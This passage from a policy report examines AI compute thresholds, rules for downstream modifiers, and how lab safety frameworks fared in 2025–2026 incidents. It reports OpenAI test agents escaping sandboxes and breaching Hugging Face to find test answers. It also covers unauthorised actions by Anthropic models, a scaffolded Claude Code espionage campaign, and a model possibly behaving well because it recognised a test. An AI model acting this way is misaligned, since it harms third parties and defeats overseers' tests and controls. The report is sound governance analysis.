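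Unlike the other methods, using more computation at inference requires no further training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. They propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. They concede that this would be difficult to enforce, particularly for mathematics and coding, and that the cost of each answer limits the use of inference to get around a training threshold. The proposal would also be hard to apply because customers can choose how much computation to use, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

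*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European threshold, a revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them attaches duties to inference. This is accurate for the thresholds, but the European Code of Practice lists increased inference compute as a possible reason to reassess a model that is already covered. The omission matters most for models below the threshold, because their developers have no such assessment to update.

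European, American and British authorities have also had no independent technical way to verify compute figures and have relied on developers' own, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25.

### Thresholds as a first filter

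Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction error, lower error usually improves its capabilities, and greater capabilities usually increase the risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. They defend thresholds only as a way to choose which models deserve a closer look. The safeguards a developer needs should then depend on the results of capability tests and risk assessments.

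Other regulators use simple measures in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before studying the ecological risk in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess systemic risks. Exceeding either threshold does not establish how dangerous a site or platform is.

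Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, a narrower measure than the EU's. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that recalculating the total for every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since 2024, as DeepSeek's heavy use of compute for post-training shows. Heim and Koessler still want regulators to account for later gains. They recommend that testers apply fine-tuning and other enhancements when they evaluate a model, and repeat the evaluation periodically on enhanced versions.

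This defence works well for models that a threshold includes unnecessarily, because later tests can show that they are harmless. It is weaker for models that the threshold leaves out, since their developers may never have to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. Heim and Koessler recognise that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and suggest adding other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users. The European Commission's power to designate a model is meant to cover such cases, but officials must first learn that the model has become unusually capable.

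Lowering the threshold would bring more of these models under the rules, along with many smaller companies. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP instead, which would concentrate supervision on fewer developers but leave more models outside the rules.

### Companies that only build a scaffold

A company that only builds a scaffold does no training, so it can never pass the one-third threshold. The Commission treats it as a possible provider of an AI system, meaning the product built around the model, and leaves the duties for the model with the original developer.

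The one exception is when the developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU and another company sells a product containing it there. That company then becomes the model's provider and could have to document the model, or even assess its systemic risks, without having trained it or being able to inspect it.

The Act's rules for AI systems depend mainly on what a product is for. They ban certain practices, set requirements for high-risk uses and require some systems to be transparent. Heim and Koessler think this is the right way to deal with harms such as discrimination in hiring or education, which depend on how people use a model. But the rules are a poor fit for general capability gains, because a scaffold can make a coding agent much better at breaking into networks without changing the agent's intended use. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also applies to AI products, but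 it covers the security of the products themselves.

California's SB 53 does not treat a company that has only built a scaffold as a frontier developer, because the company has not trained a frontier model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, explicitly mentioned such products. Pistillo and Villalobos note that its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

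Liability law can apply to a scaffold builder regardless of how much compute anyone used. Tort law requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that tort law may suit companies that adapt models for a particular field, because they can foresee the harm more easily than the original developer. An injured person would still have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused the harm, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective but does not have to prove carelessness.

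Contracts can have an effect before anyone is hurt. Many developers prohibit customers from bypassing safety features, and those that provide access through an API can cut off a customer that does. A contract can also specify which company pays if a victim sues. But a firm that builds a much more capable agent for a legitimate purpose may not break any of these terms. The developer also has a commercial reason to welcome an agent that makes its model more useful.

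### Should downstream developers have duties of their own?

Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes, scaffolds or otherwise modifies another company's model. They give two main reasons to regulate downstream developers directly: the original developer cannot predict every modification, and a regulator with no power over the modifier can only ask the original developer to act. Even a simple duty to register would help officials learn who is modifying powerful models and how.

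The main objection to covering downstream developers is that there are so many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which let customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Many downstream developers are small, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules if compliance cost too much. A regulator would have to supervise them all, and there might not be enough experts to write and review their safety cases.

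Many of these companies also know little about the models they modify. One study that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A company working through an API might not notice this, and might not have enough access to repair it. It would need information and testing tools from the original developer to do a serious risk assessment.

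Regulators could instead make the original developer responsible for likely modifications. They might require it to test fine-tuned versions, vet customers, monitor how they use the model or block fine-tuning above a set size. Several developers already do some of this. But a developer that faces penalties for its customers' changes has an incentive to ban useful modifications and collect more data about them. It could also gain more power over companies that compete with its own products.

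Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules that make original developers consider downstream changes. If those prove insufficient, they suggest regulating modifiers only when the original model is already covered and the modifier either has knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or has other reason to think that the risk may be unacceptable. Warning signs would include a large improvement in a dangerous field, an explicit warning from the original developer or heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register and show either that it had not made the risk unacceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

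This proposal would cover some changes that the one-third rule misses. A 1% fine-tune would qualify if it deliberately removed a covered model's refusals or greatly improved its hacking ability. A scaffold could qualify too, but the one in the earlier example would not, because it was built on a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Williams and colleagues excluded such cases to avoid extending the rules to models that nobody supervised before. They acknowledge that a less advanced model could, in theory, become unacceptably dangerous after enough enhancement.

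In early 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, which supported their advice to monitor the market before adding duties. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues cite it as an example of attackers building models into their own systems. The case makes the danger from downstream work less speculative, but it also shows that registration can achieve little by itself, since a group like that would not register.

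### When the weights are open

Most of the measures Williams and colleagues propose for original developers depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Users can also cheaply undo a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities.

European law still holds the developer responsible if an open-weight model has systemic risk. The Commission exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties and allows their licences to include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A developer can enforce such a licence only if it discovers the breach and can identify who committed it.

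A modifier is better able to test an open-weight model than one available only through an API, because it can examine the weights and run any experiment it likes. Direct duties are therefore more practical for companies that modify open models, at least when they sell or publish the result. The number of models is still a problem, since the hosting site Hugging Face listed over a million by the end of 2024, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

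Someone who modifies a model privately is much harder to regulate. For example, a person might remove the refusals from an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using 0.01% as much compute. That is 5 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 3,000 times below the one-third threshold. The proposal by Williams and colleagues would cover this change because the person knowingly disabled the safeguards, but a regulator would have no obvious way to find out. Ansari notes in a paper on inference that controls outside the model, such as a cloud platform's checks on what its customers are doing, can survive such fine-tuning. These controls offer no protection if the person runs the model on a private computer.

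Goemans and colleagues argue that model-level governance therefore depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones. If extra inference compute lets open models catch up, an attacker can use one instead of trying to get past a closed model's safeguards. Stricter terms for API customers would then do little to stop the attacker, while legitimate companies would still have to follow them.

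## Have the commitments and rules held when capabilities surprised developers?

Capabilities have surprised frontier developers several times since 2025. Three well-documented surprises arose while a company was training, testing or using its own models. In a fourth case, attackers built a scaffold around a model already on sale. Only that case directly tests whether commitments and rules can cover capabilities gained after release, but the other three show how they work under pressure. Most research on whether companies keep their promises has studied what they publish, which is easier to observe than their conduct.

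### Scoring companies on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score the public record of the sixteen companies that had signed by 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised work, so a company with that score might still protect its weights well without disclosing how.

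*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve safety frameworks published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework clearly defined the level of capability at which the company would pause development.

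The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

All three exercises depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they reward openness and good drafting. They can't show whether a company would notice that a model had become more dangerous, or how quickly it would act. OpenAI had the highest score on the White House commitments in 2025, but the following summer it took more than a week to notice that its own models had broken into another company.

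### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. To find out what the models could do, it used weaker safeguards than its products have. The most important model was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

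According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out onto the internet, shared discoveries with one another and broke into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. No person had told them to do this. They obtained limited private data and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

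Nobody was monitoring the research model at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

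OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed one known weakness and rebuilt the affected service. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so the tests resumed. The break-in followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert and four days before OpenAI linked the two. OpenAI concedes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

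The Preparedness Framework did little to prevent any of this. It requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at High. The framework therefore gave the company little reason to take more care with a research model of similar size that would never reach customers. OpenAI says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have stopped the incident. If that is right, the company had adequate safeguards but used them where its framework called for them, on products intended for customers.

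OpenAI's response was substantial. It locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. Its new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the monitored activity.

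The research model had not been deployed, so none of this was a post-deployment gain. But some of the extra ability came from familiar sources. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and that by pooling their work they could do far more than any one alone. In effect, they had improvised their own scaffold. Testing a single agent with an ordinary token budget would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

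The incident depended on the agents' willingness to break the rules as well as their capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports evidence that training may have inadvertently strengthened this tendency. During one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. The agents were also reluctant to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Better elicitation might have revealed the models' capabilities without showing how they would behave when stuck.

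### Does Europe's research exemption cover such tests?

In July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Each affected outside organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models.

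These events have become the first test of the European Commission's new powers over model providers. In October, the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Officials had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

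The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) says that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission still said publicly that it had only asked questions and was assessing the replies. It wants to know, among other things, whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. Bertuzzi (2026) points out in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that this leaves open whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers doubt that it does, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure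 of risk assessment during internal research.

The lawyers' argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to sell. It is weaker for Sol, which played a smaller part in the incident. If Sol was already on the market in July, OpenAI had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks, and a test that went wrong would be relevant evidence. The Commission can also cite its guidelines on a model's lifecycle and on internal use, though a court might find that they go further than the Act allows.

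A narrow reading of the Act would leave a large gap, because California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident either. That reading would matter much less for capabilities gained after release. Once a model is on the market, its provider can't rely on an exemption for work done beforehand, so the provider would still have to reassess a model that outsiders have improved, even if the Commission lost.

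### Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI's framework did better with Astra, Sol's successor. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a level no earlier model had reached. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that level and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed the rating.

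OpenAI's testing of Astra shows why one benchmark is not enough. Astra scored 100% on a test of attacking software through known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws along the way. Human experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

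To release Astra, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using the model for attacks and against the model taking harmful actions on its own. To prevent criminal use, it trained the model to refuse more reliably and applied stricter limits to accounts that seemed risky. It also planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To stop the model from taking harmful actions on its own, it set up automated monitoring that can halt a task partway through. OpenAI warned customers that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

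Astra did better than Sol, though some risk remained. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on its other filters to catch the requests that Astra didn't refuse. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the simulation as a test.

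Here the framework worked as intended. OpenAI found a dangerous capability before release, delayed the model and added protections. It is less clear whether the company kept its promise to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. It paused some of Astra's training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it told the public that the model was Critical. OpenAI wrote the new safety requirements and decided when it had met them, so outsiders have little basis for judging the decision.

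Astra's rating also takes some later gains into account. OpenAI describes the dangerous ability as one that Astra has "with the right tools and access", and it tested the model with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face. Astra is already rated Critical, the highest cybersecurity level, so a better outside scaffold could not push it over another threshold. Such a scaffold could still move Sol from High to Critical, and OpenAI would not automatically have to test Sol again.

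### Anthropic's threshold, met by forecast

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic faced a threshold that could not be assessed by testing a single model. Under its framework, the threshold is reached if AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. In its August Risk Report, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, but by less than a factor of two.

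METR, which read the unredacted version, was less sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from one set of the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

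A second METR study used about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already passed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

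Anthropic changed its position in documents written for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The next version, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2* (2026), is dated 10 November. In a passage that Zinner quotes, the company says it has met the threshold, judging by its general pace of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

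Companies have good reason to base safeguards on a forecast. A benchmark can show that research has sped up only after it has happened, so a company that waits for proof will apply its safeguards late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion and few of the reasons for it.

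Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Under the framework, Anthropic plans to respond with steps such as recording all critical development work and looking for security threats from both staff and AI systems. In the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

Twenty days later, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on its next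 AI model to improve safety*).

There is little evidence that the framework led to this decision. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants. He also said that no security incident caused the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The threshold may have influenced him, but the company's written commitments did not require it to pause releases and do not prevent it from resuming them.

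One of the new measures does address how Anthropic uses its own models. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Such a delay would give testers time to study a model before it speeds up development of the next one, but it would not affect what customers build with a model after its release.

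### The espionage campaign built on Claude Code

The oldest case is the most directly relevant to capabilities gained after release. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding product, for spying. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few.

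The attackers used a model that Anthropic had released and tested. They built a scaffold that connected Claude to common hacking tools and divided each attack into smaller jobs, without retraining the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Some security experts doubted that the attacks were as automated as Anthropic said, because the company published few technical details that others could check.

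The scaffold let the attackers do more with Claude than they could have without it, and Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop them. Anthropic did not report how well Claude would have done without the scaffold, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the danger came from the attackers' engineering and how much from the model itself.

Anthropic's safety framework played almost no part in the response. The version then in force had no threshold for hacking ability, so the model could not have crossed one even with a better scaffold. The company caught the attackers through its ordinary monitoring for misuse. It investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection. It could do this only because the attackers were using its servers.

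The law did not force the disclosure either. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules for models. Today, the same campaign would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European Code of Practice, so a signatory would have five days to report it, even though outsiders had built the scaffold. California law would probably not require a report, because the known harm was stolen information rather than death, injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophe.

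Only the developer's monitoring therefore worked, and only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. Monitoring also can't reveal how many similar campaigns went unnoticed. Anthropic's filters have failed without anyone at the company realising. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger notes that the company's report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which had led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

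## How can each commitment or rule be revised, and how firmly does it bind?

After the surprises of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed some of their practices within weeks. A company can change its written commitments almost as quickly, because it needs nobody else's consent. A safety framework is therefore easier to extend to a new source of capability than a law or any other instrument, and also easier to weaken.

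### Who can amend a company's framework?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors but cannot veto the changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version, with a log of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect.

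That log lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026. The second came thirteen months after the first, but five of the nine took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the recent versions made small changes.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations. The chief executive or their delegate then decides. Under the framework, leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board of directors can reverse those decisions, and one of its committees can review them. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but does not promise to change it. Google also promises to review its framework yearly, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate.

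A company can also lower its safeguards without changing the text of its commitment, if the text already allows it. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must publicly announce the reduction and remain more protective than the competitor.

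### What can Europe change without new legislation?

The AI Act sets out the duties of model providers and the maximum fines, so only the European Parliament and the Council can change them, on a proposal from the Commission. Making a company that only builds scaffolds responsible for a model's systemic risks would almost certainly require amending the Act. The Digital Omnibus passed quickly by European standards, but legislators wanted to postpone an approaching deadline for high-risk AI systems.

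The Commission can change some technical provisions by delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold this way, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can also update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate models below the threshold. Those criteria already include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could probably add inference compute to them without new legislation, although a court might have to decide how far "updating" the criteria can go.

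The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own. They contain the one-third rule for companies that modify a model and the decision to leave most inference compute out of the total, so it could change both within months. But guidelines only interpret the Act and cannot create new duties.

The Code of Practice can also be revised, and the Act directs the AI Office to encourage revisions. Independent experts drafted the current version with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. A company that dislikes a stricter version can decline to sign it.

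### Updates in California and New York

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It could recommend a lower compute threshold, for example, or one that counts inference compute. The Legislature can ignore the advice, and changing the law takes a new bill. The yearly review does not cover the phrase "substantially modified", which each large developer interprets for itself.

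New York amended the RAISE Act before any of its duties took effect. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a report every year. The department can make rules to carry out the law, so it can settle some details without another vote by the legislature, but the compute and revenue thresholds are in the statute.

| Instrument | Who decides on a change | Pace so far |
|---|---|---|
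| Anthropic's policy | The Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nine versions in under three years |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Two versions, 16 months apart |
| Google's framework | Google | Four versions in about two years |
| The AI Act | Parliament and the Council | Over three years for the Act; about seven months for the Digital Omnibus |
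| The EU's compute threshold and designation criteria | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Threshold still 10^25 FLOP, as in the original Act |
| The Commission's guidelines | The Commission | About three months from consultation to publication |
| The EU Code of Practice | Independent experts draft it; the Commission and member states assess it | About nine months to draft |
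| SB 53 | The Legislature and the governor, with yearly advice from 2027 | About nine months from introduction to signature |
| The RAISE Act | The Legislature and the governor; the Department of Financial Services can make rules | Amended within months of signature |

*How each instrument can change. The times are from past cases and do not limit future ones.*

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

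The most disputed revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Each threshold required a set level of protection, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic could not provide that protection in time, it would have to stop.

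Version 3.0 divided this promise into two lists. The shorter one contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining the filters and security of ASL-3, the level it had already reached. The other list turned the more demanding measures, such as protecting model weights against theft by most governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would promote these recommendations but could not commit to following them alone.

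Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents this as a response to a collective-action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

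Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons in its announcement of the new version. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, some planned safeguards seemed impossible for a single company to achieve alone. The announcement cites a report by the think tank RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine their purpose.

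Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). His most important argument is that the old policy made honest testing harder. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause for years, and Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The argument applies especially to gains from scaffolds and extra computation, because a company with a reason not to find a capability can always test for it less thoroughly.

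Karnofsky also argues that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He believes many teams at Anthropic would not have cooperated on making its models resist jailbreaks aimed at biological and chemical weapons without the old policy. Preparing for the higher levels did not create the same urgency, because nobody saw a realistic way to reach them. The new policy has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic can miss without having to stop anything. He accepts that it may be a weaker incentive.

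Karnofsky denies that such policies were ever meant to make one company pause alone. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

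### Did Anthropic drop the promise when it began to bind?

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise just as it was becoming difficult to keep. They argued that a commitment a company can delete at that point was never binding.

The timing gives them some support. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". If that threshold had been crossed, the company would have had to produce an "affirmative case", a documented explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Karnofsky also writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then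 without a pause or something close to it.

Other facts favour Anthropic. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year. The company had concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the research threshold, and had voluntarily published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. The critics are therefore right that Anthropic gave up the promise once it could see that keeping it would become difficult, but the company had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Karnofsky thinks this was the right time for the change, because waiting until the last possible moment would have sent competitors a worse signal.

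Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new version at first but later came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding comparable reports. But they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause alone, and they prefer an open admission to a promise it would not keep.

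Williams and Freund say the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. The old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not have similar ones. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should also campaign harder for regulation.

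Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new models doesn't contradict him, since the company presented it as voluntary. A company can thus pause without having promised to, but without a promise, outsiders cannot predict whether it will pause again.

### Rewording the AI research threshold

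Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has redefined it four times since. The definition matters because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which places further duties on Anthropic. If Anthropic then leaves important information out of the public Risk Report, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full version. Anthropic must also delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

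Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could not tell whether this meant twice as much progress or researchers who were twice as productive. Version 3.1, published five weeks later, specified progress. That is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' output need not double progress if they also need more computing power for their experiments. Anthropic said on its updates page that the revision did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but the policy's own change log mentions "some substantive changes".

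Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI only keeps progress steady. Suppose ideas became harder to find, which would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to its earlier level. AI would then account for half of all progress, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady rate gives little reason to expect that. The definition is coherent, but it leaves out a situation in which the company would depend heavily on AI for its research.

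In another respect, the wording has become broader. Version 3.0 covered what "a model" could do, while Version 3.4 covers the overall pace of AI progress, including an acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. Gains from scaffolds, extra computation and large groups of agents can therefore count, even if no single model would cross the threshold in a test. This wording allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met in November based on a forecast.

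### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI waited longer to revise its rules. Axios reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dates back to 2023, which is fair as a description of its basic design, but the April 2025 version lists twelve groups of changes, including new criteria for which capabilities to track and more detail on elicitation. OpenAI largely put off deciding how to treat Critical models, writing that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model".

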